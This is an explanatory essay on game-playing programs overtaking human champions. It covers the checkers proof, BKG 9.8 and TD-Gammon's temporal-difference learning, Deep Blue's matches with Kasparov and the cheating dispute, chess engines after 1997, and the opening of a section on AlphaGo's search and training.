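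There is better evidence that Chinook was superior to everyone else. It won only two and lost one of its 70 games against Lafferty, whom Schaeffer's team considered the second-best human player, but its wider record is stronger evidence. According to Schaeffer and Lake, by 1996 it had lost one of its last 242 games against the world's strongest players. The American federation rated it at 2712 points, 80 more than the best human, which implies an expected score of about 0.61 per game. This record and rating justify calling Chinook superhuman, at least against the players still active in 1996, when the team retired it from competition.

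### The 2007 proof

If checkers was a draw under perfect play, as grandmasters had long suspected, a perfect player would never lose to anyone, including Tinsley at his best. Schaeffer's team had meanwhile continued building its databases, stopped in the late 1990s because the problem was still too hard, and resumed in 2001. The databases for up to eight pieces had originally taken seven years to compute but now took a month. By 2005 the team had solved every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion, and could concentrate on connecting them to the start of the game.

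One program chose which positions to investigate, and others searched forwards from them until they reached the databases or otherwise settled the result. In April 2007 the team completed a proof that checkers is a draw.

The proof has to show that each side can avoid losing. A defender needs only one good move in each position, but that move must work against every reply. Black, who moves first, has seven possible opening moves. Moving a man from square 9 to square 13, in the standard numbering, secures a draw. White has seven replies, and the team showed that Black gets at least a draw against all of them. One reply, from 22 to 17, also limits Black to a draw. For Black's other six opening moves, the team needed to find only one White reply that prevents a Black win.

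This asymmetry let the team ignore most positions. *Checkers Is Solved* estimates that the forward search examined around 10^14 positions. Together with the 39 trillion in the databases, that is less than one in a million of the roughly 5 × 10^20 possible positions. The team checked its results for consistency and had some of the computations independently verified. An undetected error is still possible, but one deep in the tree would be unlikely to change the result for the starting position.

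*Checkers Is Solved* argues that a solution would establish computers as better than all fallible humans. The solution guarantees that nobody can beat the program from the standard starting position, which no number of match wins could guarantee. But it doesn't show that the 1994 version of Chinook was better than Tinsley, or that a perfect program would often beat him. Tinsley almost never made a losing mistake, and he could have drawn every game by avoiding them.

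The proof also doesn't show which drawing move to choose against an opponent who can make mistakes. Chinook favoured draws in which the opponent had more chances to go wrong. In all three of its wins against Oldbury, then the official human champion, the program had reported the game as a draw before he made his losing mistake.

The proof also does not cover most tournament games, which begin with three moves chosen at random. In a 2007 news report, Kenneth Chang wrote that the team had solved 21 of the 156 such openings. That left some theoretical hope for human players, but Alexander Moiseyev, who was the world champion in that form of the game and had never played Chinook, told Chang that people could no longer compete with computers.

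## Backgammon: BKG 9.8 and TD-Gammon

Chinook relied on deep search, which is of little use in backgammon. Two dice can fall in 21 ways, and a player typically has about 20 legal plays for each roll, so every extra turn of look-ahead multiplies the number of positions by about 400. Programmers therefore had to focus mostly on the evaluation function. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist at Carnegie-Mellon University, built one by hand, and in 1979 his program BKG 9.8 beat the world champion. In the 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained an evaluation function through self-play. His program, TD-Gammon, was a much stronger player than BKG 9.8, although its match record is weaker.

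In backgammon, two players each have 15 pieces, which they move in opposite directions along a track of 24 points according to the dice. The first player to take all their pieces off the board wins. Two or more pieces on a point block the opponent from landing there. An opponent who lands on a single piece, called a blot, sends it back to the start. A player who wins before the loser has taken off any pieces scores a gammon, worth double.

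Before rolling, a player may also offer to double the stake, and the opponent must either accept or concede the game at the current stake. If the opponent accepts, only the opponent may offer the next double.

### The match in Monte Carlo

In Berliner's first version, each feature of a position had a fixed weight, which could be right only on average. He then sorted positions into classes with separate evaluation functions, but two nearly identical positions on either side of a boundary could get very different scores. The program would make bad moves to stay on the side with the higher score. In BKG 9.8 the weights changed gradually with conditions such as the stage of the game. This raised the program's score on a set of textbook problems from 45% to 66%, even though Berliner had tuned the older version on those problems.

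Luigi Villa of Italy had just become world champion when he played BKG on 15 July 1979, for a winner-take-all purse of $5,000. The program ran in Pittsburgh and communicated by satellite with a robot in Monte Carlo, which had got tangled in a stage curtain at the opening ceremony. A human assistant rolled its dice. Berliner (1980), in *Computer Backgammon*, describes the five games:

| Game | How it went | Score, BKG–Villa |
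|---|---|---|
| 1 | BKG doubled, Villa accepted, and BKG won | 2–0 |
| 2 | BKG doubled and Villa declined | 3–0 |
| 3 | Villa doubled, BKG accepted and came from behind to win | 5–0 |
| 4 | Villa doubled and BKG declined | 5–1 |
| 5 | Villa doubled, BKG accepted and won a race | 7–1 |

BKG was lucky in both games in which it accepted a double from Villa. In the third game, the watching experts thought it should have declined the double. Villa was already taking his pieces off when poor rolls forced him to leave a blot, and then another, which BKG hit. If Villa had won that game, the score would have been 3–2.

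In the fifth game BKG fell behind in the race. Each side then took 12 turns, and BKG's dice totalled 31 more than Villa's. Berliner gives the standard deviation of one roll as 4.3, which makes it 4.3 × √24, or about 21, for the difference over 24 rolls. A player would outroll the opponent by 31 or more only about 7% of the time. Even then BKG had roughly a 20% chance of winning. It won by rolling a double six, which took off its last four pieces.

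Berliner later found that BKG had failed to make the best play in eight of 73 positions where it had a choice, while Villa had made the technically correct play almost every time. Berliner (1980), in *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion*, concludes that Villa was "certainly the better player", and he had told Villa much the same on the night of the match.

### Why seven points prove little

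Berliner estimated that a good intermediate player would win about a third of seven-point matches against a world-class player, while an equal would win half. BKG's victory was therefore only one and a half times as likely if it was Villa's equal as if it was a good intermediate player, so the result is very weak evidence of which it was.

Judging by the forecasts, the result wasn't much of an upset, either. Bookmakers offered 3 to 2 on BKG and 1 to 2 on Villa, which implies about a 37% chance for BKG after removing their margin. Paul Magriel, a former world champion who had helped with the program, had estimated its chances at 35 to 40%.

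The better player is more likely to win a longer match. Suppose each game is worth one point and the weaker player wins 45% of them. That player wins a match to seven points about 36% of the time, but a match to 25 only about 24% of the time. The doubling cube increases the influence of luck, because one game can be worth several points and fewer games decide the match. BKG and Villa played only five games.

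Villa's own title shows how much the length of a match can matter. He won it in a match to 25 points against Jeff Westheimer, who led 15–5 after 12 games, according to Robertie's *1979 Monte Carlo World Championship* (1980). Villa later trailed 13–21 before coming back to win. If the same games had counted towards a match to seven, Westheimer would have been champion and BKG would have had a different opponent.

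The match did show that a program could play respectable backgammon with almost no search. Berliner rated BKG an advanced intermediate, which fits its result in a small tournament of intermediate players that May, where it won two matches before losing to the eventual winner.

### How TD-Gammon learned

Tesauro's earlier program, Neurogammon, was a neural network that he trained on recorded expert games. It won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad and reached a strong intermediate level. For TD-Gammon he dropped the expert games and had the network play both sides.

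The network's input described the board, including how many pieces each side had at each location. Its four outputs estimated the probabilities of a normal win or a gammon by either side. Ignoring the doubling cube, estimates of 50% for a White win, 15% for a White gammon, 30% for a Black win and 5% for a Black gammon give White an expected gain of 0.50 + 2 × 0.15 − 0.30 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.40 points. On each turn the program scored every legal move this way and played the one with the best expected result for the side to move.

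TD-Gammon learned by temporal-difference learning, which moves the estimate for one position towards the estimate for the next. Samuel's checkers program was a forerunner, but it relied on a fixed piece count to keep its scores meaningful. TD-Gammon instead used the actual result, which replaced the next estimate at the end of each game. Early in training, only the estimates for the last few positions had much connection with winning. As those estimates improved, they became useful targets for the positions before them.

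The rule in Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, is, for each output,

change in weights = α × (Y(t+1) − Y(t)) × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k), summed over k = 1 to t

Here Y(t) is the estimate at step t, and α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. The gradient ∇Y(k) measures how much the estimate at step k would change if each weight changed slightly. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly a correction applies to earlier estimates. When λ is 0, the correction applies only to the estimate at step t, and when λ is 1, it applies equally to every estimate up to and including step t.

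A much smaller evaluation function, with invented numbers, makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Let White's estimated chance of winning be

Y = 0.5 − 0.05 × (White's blots) + 0.04 × (points White blocks)

With two blots and three blocked points, Y = 0.52. White then turns one blot into a blocked point, which leaves one blot and four blocked points, and Y = 0.61. The difference is 0.09. In a formula this simple, the gradient for each weight is just the count that it multiplies, here 2 and 3. With α = 0.01 and λ = 0, the new weights are

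blots: −0.05 + 0.01 × 0.09 × 2 = −0.0482

blocked points: 0.04 + 0.01 × 0.09 × 3 = 0.0427

The estimate for the first position rises from 0.52 to about 0.532, roughly an eighth of the way to 0.61. If λ had been 0.5, the next update would have adjusted the weights for this position again, at half strength.

The update also made blots look slightly less harmful, because two were on the board when White's prospects improved. A single update can't show which feature was responsible for the improvement, but over many thousands of games the errors tend to cancel.

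### Raw inputs, features and search

In the first experiments, Tesauro gave the network only the raw positions of the pieces and random starting weights. At first it played randomly, and games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 between people. Within a few thousand games it had learned to hit blots, block points and avoid leaving blots of its own. After 200,000 games, a network with 40 hidden units (the units between input and output) played about as well as Neurogammon. Boyan (1992) independently confirmed that the method worked.

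Self-play alone matched training on expert games, but it did not produce a master-level player. For version 1.0, Tesauro added the features he had designed by hand for Neurogammon, such as a measure of a blockade's strength. Version 2.0 had more training and a shallow search. For each of the most promising moves, it found the opponent's best reply with each of the 21 possible rolls, then averaged the results, weighted by each roll's probability.

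TD-Gammon's best-known results therefore came from a program with some human knowledge built in. Tesauro (1994), in *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play*, credits the added features with raising it from strong intermediate to strong master level, but that version also used search and had trained for longer. *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002) reports that the program's positional judgement rivalled that of experts even without search, and that the program surpassed the best human players when search was added.

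### Results against experts

| Version | Training games | Opponents | Games played | Net points | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | 300,000 | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | 800,000 | Kent Goulding, Kit Woolsey, Wilcox Snellings, Joe Sylvester, Joe Russell | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 (1993) | 1,500,000 | Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |
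| 3.1 (1998) | over 6,000,000 | Davis | 100 | −8 | −0.08 |

TD-Gammon lost all four sessions, but no single session shows that the humans were better. Each game is won by at least one point, so the standard deviation between equal players is at least one point per game. Over 51 games, the standard error of the average is therefore at least 0.14. None of the four average losses reaches two standard errors, and doubling makes the true uncertainty larger. In the 1998 session, TD-Gammon lost 32 points in one game after a bad double. It had never trained with the doubling cube, and Tesauro had added a standard formula for those decisions after training.

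The quality of individual moves is better evidence. In a rollout, a computer plays out each candidate move thousands of times with different dice and compares the average results. According to rollouts of the 1998 games, TD-Gammon lost 0.05 points per game through errors in moving its pieces, while Davis lost 0.18. A program doing a rollout can make the same mistakes as the player it is evaluating, but Tesauro reports that rollouts by even intermediate-level programs had proved reliable for most move decisions.

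Experts agreed. Robertie, by then a former world champion, thought version 2.1 would be the favourite against anyone in a long session because it never got tired or careless. He estimated that BKG would have lost 0.3 to 0.4 points per game to world-class players, and TD-Gammon 1.0 only 0.2 to 0.25. Woolsey, one of the world's top players, analysed dozens of TD-Gammon's games and considered its positional judgement far better than his own, but he still claimed an edge in technical positions where a person could calculate the answer. The later versions were probably superhuman at moving the pieces, though not at doubling.

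### What experts learned from it

For about 30 years, experts had almost all played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by using the 1 to move a piece from their 6 point to their 5 point. This move, called slotting, leaves a single piece exposed on a valuable point in the hope of covering it next turn. TD-Gammon's rollouts favoured using the 1 to separate the two pieces furthest from home. Robertie published the analysis in 1992, and a few leading players tried the new move and did well. By 1995 slotting had virtually disappeared from tournaments, though it later regained some support for 2-1. The rollouts covered far more games than any player could, so they are better evidence than a few tournament wins, which are weak evidence for the same reason that BKG's win was.

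TD-Gammon also chose a different move from the one Sylvester had played with a double four in the final of the 1988 World Cup. Three expert commentators had approved his move. The program's own choice scored nearly a tenth of a point better in its rollouts, and most experts accepted the result.

The network could choose between good moves even though its estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which can be larger than the difference between the moves. Tesauro's explanation is that the positions a player chooses between are very similar, so the network's errors on them are similar too. If the true values of two moves are +0.20 and +0.15 and the network overrates both by 0.12, it still picks the better one.

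### Why backgammon suited the method

Tesauro gave several reasons why self-play worked so well in backgammon. The dice forced the network into a wide variety of positions, including ones its own strategy would have avoided. In a game without chance, two copies of a program can keep repeating a narrow set of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that works against itself, as researchers had seen in checkers and Go. The dice and the mostly forward movement of the pieces also ensured that even random games ended, so the network always got a result to learn from.

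In backgammon, a small change in the position also usually changes the chance of winning only slightly, whereas moving one chess piece by one square can turn a win into a loss. Simple rules such as "blots are bad" produce better play than a typical beginner's, which gave the network a good base for learning the exceptions. Tesauro expected such rules to be much less useful in chess and Go, where a piece's value depends more on the pieces around it.

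Pollack and Blair tested how much of TD-Gammon's success came from the game itself by replacing temporal-difference learning with a much cruder method. They randomly changed a network's weights and had the changed network play the original. If the changed network won at least three games out of four, they moved the original's weights slightly towards the new ones. After 20,000 rounds, the network lost about 67% of its games, down from 100%, against Pubeval, a strong benchmark program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences.

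This supports the idea that backgammon is a forgiving game to learn by self-play. But Tesauro (1998) replied that such networks typically score only about 40% against the benchmark. The crude method therefore hardly explains how TD-Gammon reached master level.

Tesauro's reasons are plausible, but nobody had tested them by, for example, training the same network on a version of backgammon without dice. Dice can't be essential, because Logistello tuned its evaluation function through self-play in Othello, which has none. Tesauro suggested that programs for games without dice could get the variety they needed by starting from random positions or choosing some moves at random. Early attempts at chess and Go were encouraging, but the programs were much weaker than the best human players, and self-play did not produce superhuman Go until AlphaGo and its successors.

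## Chess: Deep Blue against Kasparov

IBM's Deep Blue, built to beat the world chess champion, relied on Shannon's method of search and evaluation rather than on self-play. It lost 4–2 to the champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996 and beat him 3½–2½ in May 1997. Those games, and the matches that other programs played over the next decade, suggest that machines overtook humans at chess some time after the 1997 match, although many people date the change to that match.

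### How Deep Blue chose a move

Deep Blue shortened its minimax search with alpha-beta pruning. The tree below has the same end scores as the earlier minimax example, and the program works through it row by row.

| White's move | Black's reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +1 | +6 | exactly +1 |
| B | +9 | −7 | skipped | −7 or less |
| C | 0 | skipped | skipped | 0 or less |

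After the first row, White is sure of at least +1 by playing A. The first reply to B scores +9, but Black may have a better one. The second reply scores −7, so Black can hold B to −7 or lower. B is therefore worse than A whatever the third reply scores, and the program skips that reply. It drops C after one reply for the same reason. The program still plays A, after scoring six positions instead of nine.

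The saving depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. If it had tried C first, then B, then A, it would have had to score eight positions. Chess programs therefore run a shallow search and use the results to order the moves for a deeper one. With 30 legal moves in each position and perfect ordering, looking three moves ahead for each side means scoring about 54,000 positions instead of 729 million.

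The rest of Deep Blue's speed came from hardware. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had started the project as a student at Carnegie Mellon, designed a chip only for chess. *IBM's Deep Blue chess grandmaster chips* (Hsu, 1999) gives its speed as 2 to 2.5 million positions per second. The 1997 machine had 480 of these chips. Its 30 general-purpose processors searched the first part of each line of play, and the chips searched the last few moves.

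*Deep Blue* (2002), by Hsu, Murray Campbell and Joseph Hoane, gives the machine's average speed during the 1997 match as 126 million positions per second, about an eighth of the chips' combined maximum. IBM's publicised figure of 200 million was typical of quiet positions. Schaeffer's *A Gamut of Games* (2001) puts the human rate at two positions per second.

In a three-minute search, Deep Blue looked about 12 half-moves ahead, or six moves by each side. Without pruning, it would have had to score around 5 × 10^17 positions, which would have taken more than 130 years at its speed. Deep Blue also searched some lines much further than others. For example, if one reply was far better than all the alternatives, it treated that reply as forced and extended the search along that line. It could therefore search sharp sequences of checks and captures to more than twice the normal depth.

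The evaluation function had about 8,000 features, each with its own weight. The team set some weights by hand and others automatically. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) reports that Tesauro used the neural-network techniques behind TD-Gammon to help tune the weights.

Much of Deep Blue's chess knowledge came from Joel Benjamin, an American grandmaster who worked for IBM full-time from August 1996. In *Wolff Morrow* (2007), a reply to a reader of that name, Benjamin describes forcing the machine to play blocked positions until it learned to value "levers", pawn moves that open such positions. He thought the team might have set the value of levers unusually high to make sure the machine would play them.

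Benjamin and other grandmasters also prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions. Beyond the book, Deep Blue gave extra credit to moves that had done well in a collection of 700,000 grandmaster games. For endings with five or fewer pieces, it could look up the exact result in a database, as Chinook did in checkers.

### Philadelphia, 1996

Kasparov had beaten Deep Thought, an earlier version of the machine, in both games of a match in 1989. In Philadelphia he lost the first game, which made Deep Blue the first computer to beat a reigning world champion in a game at normal tournament speed. He then won three of the other five games and drew two.

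The people running Deep Blue contributed to two of Kasparov's wins. In the second game, a configuration error left Deep Blue without its opening book, although it used statistics from grandmaster games to follow known lines until move 13. In the fifth, Kasparov offered a draw after 23 moves, but IBM's team declined and Deep Blue lost.

The last game showed a weakness in Deep Blue. Kasparov avoided tactics and improved his position slowly, while Deep Blue moved its pieces into a corner where they had almost no moves. The danger developed over more moves than Deep Blue could search ahead, and its evaluation function didn't recognise the problem. Most experts expected Kasparov to win the rematch easily.

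### New York, 1997

The new machine was about twice as fast, and its evaluation function had changed even more. Kasparov prepared for the old machine. He later wrote that he had followed the conventional advice to avoid early confrontation, manoeuvre slowly and wait for positional mistakes, and that this worked perfectly in the first game but never again.

| Game | White | Result | What happened |
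|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kasparov | Kasparov won | He gave up a rook for a bishop and a pawn, and his advancing pawns decided the game |
| 2 | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won | Kasparov resigned in a position that he could have drawn |
| 3 | Kasparov | Draw | He had strong pressure but gave up a pawn and got no real winning chances |
| 4 | Deep Blue | Draw | Short of time, he missed at least one win |
| 5 | Kasparov | Draw | He missed a win at move 44 |
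| 6 | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won | Kasparov lost in 19 moves from a bad opening |

In the second game Kasparov chose a cramped, blocked position of the kind that programs usually misplayed. By move 36 Deep Blue could have won two pawns with its queen. Most programs of the time would have done so, but the captures would have let Kasparov push a central pawn and activate his pieces. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns and then moved its bishop to the square in front of Kasparov's central pawn (37.Be4), which left him with no active play.

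Deep Blue's 45th move then turned a winning position into a drawn one. Kasparov could have given up his bishop, brought his queen close to the white king, and forced a draw with repeated checks that the king could not escape. He resigned instead. His assistants told him about the draw over lunch the next day, and he thought for five minutes before agreeing that he had missed it.

The score was level before the sixth game. Kasparov chose the Caro-Kann Defence, which he rarely played. In *1997 Rematch*, Seirawan, one of the match commentators, calls the choice a great disappointment because the opening did not suit Kasparov's style. On move seven Kasparov attacked a knight with a pawn. Deep Blue replied with a known refutation, giving up the knight for a pawn next to the black king, and Kasparov never got his pieces out.

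Schaeffer and Plaat thought Kasparov had played two standard moves in the wrong order. Kasparov later said he had chosen the line on purpose because he believed a computer would not give up a knight without an immediate gain. But Deep Blue had the sacrifice in its opening book. Miguel Illescas, one of the grandmasters on IBM's team, said in a 2009 interview that they had added it the morning of the game. The rules allowed this, and human players prepare openings too, but it makes the sixth game very weak evidence of how well the machine could search or judge a position.

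### The cheating dispute

After the third game, Kasparov publicly suggested that a person might have chosen some of Deep Blue's moves in the second game. He could not see how a computer could find 37.Be4, which he thought only a few top players would find, and then miss what he called an easy draw.

Schaeffer and Plaat had an ordinary explanation. Deep Blue normally spent three minutes on a move but took about 15 over this one. It first rated the queen move highest, then looked for an alternative when a deeper search lowered that move's score. It could search deeply enough to cover the consequences of the bishop move, but the drawing sequence at the end ran slightly beyond that depth. Kasparov missed the draw too, so it can't have been easy to find.

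IBM denied that anyone had helped the machine during play. Its staff did change the program between games, as the rules allowed, and Hsu confirms that they adjusted the evaluation weights. Kasparov asked for the machine's logs, which record its calculations at each move. IBM refused at first but later published them on its website.

In the comments under *Deep Blue's cheating move* (Silver, 2015), another reader quotes Benjamin as saying that, in the logs, every move Deep Blue played was already its top choice just before it played it. Critics replied that IBM could have edited the logs before releasing them. That is possible, but a suspicion isn't evidence that IBM did so.

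Later engines give a more independent check:

- In 2006 Mader (2006), in *Game 2, IBM Kasparov vs. Deep Blue, move 36.axb5*, a post on a computer-chess forum, reported that some current engines found the bishop move. But Fritz 9 did not choose the pawn exchange before it after a day of analysis, and neither did Deep Shredder 9 after two.
- In 2007 Benjamin's correspondent found that Fritz 10 agreed with all but three of Deep Blue's moves in the game, and that every program he tried played 37.Be4 instantly.
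- By 2015 the leading engines Houdini 4, Stockfish 6 and Komodo 8 all chose the pawn exchange as well. Silver adds that White could also have won by starting with the queen move and playing the bishop move afterwards, so the order that had seemed so mysterious was not essential.

This refutes Kasparov's argument that the moves were beyond a computer, but it doesn't prove that Deep Blue found them unaided in 1997. Only a rerun with the same program and settings could have come close to proving that, and IBM never arranged one. Nobody has produced positive evidence of human help, and Deep Blue's search explains the moves well enough without it.

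Some of Kasparov's other complaints had more substance. IBM's team could study his whole career, but he had no recent games by the full machine to study, although a smaller version had played exhibitions. IBM was his opponent and also paid the match officials. Schaeffer and Plaat agreed that this was a legitimate concern, but noted that the same arrangement had not bothered him in 1996, when he won. Kasparov wrote, "It's my fault. I accepted the conditions."

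Kasparov also wanted a rematch. In *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, an essay for *Time* that month, he proposed ten games over 20 days, with an independent organiser, all the money going to the winner, and advance access to logs of ten games by Deep Blue. IBM's scientists would not commit to a rematch. "There are a lot of great chess players," Hoane told reporters, according to *IBM team won't commit to Kasparov rematch* in the Deseret News.

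By October IBM had refused a rematch and moved the machine to financial and medical work. *Blue funk* (Keene, 1997) quotes a spokesperson who compared the win to climbing Everest and said it was time to move on. Benjamin later said IBM had nothing to gain from another match. That motive is believable, but the decision left open whether Deep Blue or Kasparov was stronger.

### Was Deep Blue better than Kasparov?

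Some observers thought the match had already answered the question. Chabris (1997), a chess editor writing that month, called Deep Blue "one of the greatest chess players of all time". According to the *Independent*'s column *Chess*, the result showed only that a human could play like a machine when something unexpected happened. Schaeffer and Plaat admired the machine but also answered "not yet". They believed that Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to take his chances, and that Deep Blue had yet to show it could beat other top grandmasters.

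Six games are too few to settle which of these views is right. Deep Blue scored 58%, with three games drawn. The range within two standard errors of that score is about 29% to 87%, which corresponds to anything from 150 Elo points weaker than Kasparov to more than 300 points stronger. Kasparov led 6½–5½ over the two matches combined, though he played a different machine in each.

The games favour the second reading, with some qualifications. Kasparov resigned a drawn position, missed wins in two other games and lost the last game in the opening. But he missed chances partly because Deep Blue defended difficult endings very well, and defending is part of playing strength. Deep Blue also missed a draw in the first game, according to later analysis. Kasparov's poor play after the second game was partly a reaction to how well the machine had played in it. In 2016, after reviewing the match for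 a book, he said that he had gained respect for the Deep Blue team and now thought less of both his own play and the machine's.

Deep Blue never played again, so the best evidence of its strength is how other programs did against the same generation of champions. In October 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title, drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz. He won two games with the slow style that had worked against Deep Blue in 1996, then lost one to a blunder and another after an unsound sacrifice. In 2003 Kasparov drew 3–3 with Deep Junior and 2–2 with a version of Fritz. These programs ran on much slower hardware than Deep Blue, so their results are not a direct measure of its strength. But if machines had already been clearly superior in 1997, three drawn matches five and six years later would be surprising. Deep Blue was probably at champion level but was not superhuman.

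### Engines after 1997

Computers pulled ahead of the best human players in 2005 and 2006. Hydra, which, like Deep Blue, used special hardware, beat the English grandmaster Michael Adams 5½–½ in 2005. In Bonn at the end of 2006, Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2, with two wins and four draws. Deep Fritz ran on an ordinary computer with two processors. It examined about eight million positions per second, roughly a sixteenth of Deep Blue's average, but its better software more than made up for the slower search.

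The Bonn match also met several of Kasparov's objections, but Kramnik still lost. Kramnik had a copy of the program to practise against for weeks beforehand, and during games he could watch the program's screen while it was still using its opening book. IBM had changed Deep Blue between games, but in Bonn only small updates to the opening book were allowed.

Even so, one of his losses came from overlooking a checkmate in one move in a roughly level position. If he had drawn that game, the score would have been 3½–2½, the same as in 1997. A sceptic could therefore have raised the same objections in 2006 that many had raised in 1997.

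Later events made that position hard to defend. In March 2007 the engine Rybka played eight games against the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest, starting each one a pawn down, and still won 5½–2½. A pawn is a large handicap at that level. No world champion has since played a major match against an engine on equal terms.

In 2014 ChessBase, which published Silver's article, claimed that Komodo 8 could outperform Deep Blue even on a smartphone. ChessBase sells Komodo, but the claim is consistent with the fact that engines on phones beat the strongest human players. The best engines have since added neural networks to their evaluation functions, partly in response to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself.

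Chess engines are superhuman under any normal match rules. In 2025 the Computer Chess Rating Lists, a volunteer project that tests engines against one another, rated the free engine Stockfish above 3,600. The international federation rated Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human, at about 2,840. Taken at face value, the 760-point gap means Carlsen would score about 1% against Stockfish, nearly all of it from draws. The two ratings come from separate pools, but only an enormous error in the scale would make the two players equal.

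### Human-computer teams

Kasparov responded to losing by playing with a computer instead of against one. He and Veselin Topalov each used a program during their match in León in June 1998. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), he wrote that the programs had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

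Teams of this kind, which players call centaurs, seemed for a while stronger than either partner. In 2005 an online tournament allowed any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. They knew which program to trust in which kind of position and made the programs examine the critical lines more deeply. This helped a lot because engines still had large and different weaknesses. Kasparov concluded that a weak player who worked well with a machine could beat a strong computer alone, and could also beat a strong player who worked with a machine less well.

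Later events provide less evidence for the story than its popularity suggests. Kevin Kelly reported in *Wired* that centaurs, teams of humans and engines, won 53 games in a 2014 tournament and engines alone won 42. But those totals don't give success rates without the number of games each group played. The teams may also have had better hardware or openings than the engines playing alone.

Overruling the engine helps only when the engine is wrong and the human partner is right. As engines improved, such positions became rarer and harder to recognise. In a game at ordinary speed, a grandmaster who overrules a current engine will nearly always choose a move that is worse or only equally good.

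People may still improve on an engine's play when they have days for each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation permits engines, and its players choose openings, compare several programs and direct long searches. Engines can also overrate positions in which one side has extra material but no way to break through, and an experienced player may notice the error before the engine's evaluation changes. But strong correspondence players now draw almost all their games with one another, so any advantage from human skill rarely shows up in the results.

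## Go: AlphaGo and its successors

Nearly nineteen years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, AlphaGo became the first program to win a match against one of the best Go players. It used a different kind of search from Deep Blue's and learned to score positions with neural networks. Its successors are far stronger than any person in ordinary play, but in 2022 researchers found a simple trick that beat one of them almost every time.

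### Why chess methods failed

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the 361 points of a 19×19 grid, and stones never move once placed. Touching stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. A group that encloses two separate empty points is permanently safe, or alive, because the opponent can't fill both at once. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Black moves first, so White gets compensation called komi, often 6.5 points.

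A Go position typically has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 30 in chess. The first seven moves alone can be played in 94 quadrillion ways (Beheim, 2025, *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*). At Deep Blue's average speed, a program with perfect move ordering would take about 12 seconds to look six moves ahead for each side in chess, and about 45 days in Go.

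Even a much faster machine would have had no good way to score the positions it reached. In chess, counting the pieces gives a rough but useful score. In Go, every stone is worth the same and most stay on the board, so counting them is of little use. The score depends on which groups will survive, and a distant stone may decide that a hundred moves later. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) describes how players must keep judging whether a group is secure, needs another stone, or is worth sacrificing for influence elsewhere. Programmers tried to write rules for these judgments but never found an equivalent of the piece count.

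### Monte Carlo tree search

Around 2006 Crazy Stone and other programs began using Monte Carlo tree search, which needs no hand-written evaluation function. The program builds a tree one position at a time by repeating four steps:

1. **Select.** Starting from the current position, walk down the tree, choosing at each point the move with the highest priority.
2. **Expand.** On reaching a position that isn't in the tree, add it.
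3. **Evaluate.** Estimate who will win from there. The early programs finished the game with fast, partly random moves and recorded the winner.
4. **Back up.** Add the result to the running average of every move on the path, counting a win for one side as a loss for the other.

After thousands of walks, the program plays the move it has tried most often. In AlphaGo and later programs, the priority of a move is roughly

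Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of earlier walks through the move, from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, and n is the number of those walks. N is the number of walks through all the moves together. P is the probability that a neural network gives the move before any search, and c sets how much the search explores. With c = 1 and invented numbers, the position after 100 walks might be:

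| Move | P | Walks so far (n) | Average result (Q) | Bonus | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 70 | 0.55 | 0.085 | 0.635 |
| B | 0.30 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.143 | 0.643 |
| C | 0.10 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.091 | 0.541 |

The next walk goes through B, which has a worse average than A but has had fewer walks through it. If that walk returns a poor result of 0.2, B's average falls to 0.486 and its priority to 0.623, so the following walk goes through A. The search therefore spends most of its time on good moves but keeps checking the others.

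This made programs much stronger, but in 2013 Crazy Stone still needed a four-stone head start to beat the professional Yoshio Ishida. Random playouts were a crude guide to who was winning, and the programs wasted many walks on moves no good player would consider.

### How AlphaGo learned

DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought in 2014, used neural networks to improve both parts. It began with a policy network, which takes a position and gives a probability for each legal move. DeepMind trained the network by imitation learning on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an online server, until it predicted the human move 57% of the time.

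DeepMind then improved the network through reinforcement learning, by having it play earlier versions of itself. The new network beat the original in more than 80% of games.

Finally, DeepMind had the improved network play about 30 million more games against itself and took only one position from each to train a value network, which estimates the chance of winning. A network trained on whole games tended to memorise results instead of learning to judge positions, because neighbouring positions in a game are nearly identical and share the same result.

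AlphaGo's search took P from the imitation network. The stronger network worked less well there, probably because people consider a wider range of moves. To evaluate a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one fast playout.

### Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and Ke Jie

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in London. It was the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board without a head start. The two also played five faster, informal games, and Fan won two of them. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016. Fan held the second-lowest of nine professional ranks, and leading players who studied the games put AlphaGo at or just below professional standard. Schaeffer, who had led the Chinook project, said it was not yet a Deep Blue moment, because AlphaGo had not yet played a top player.

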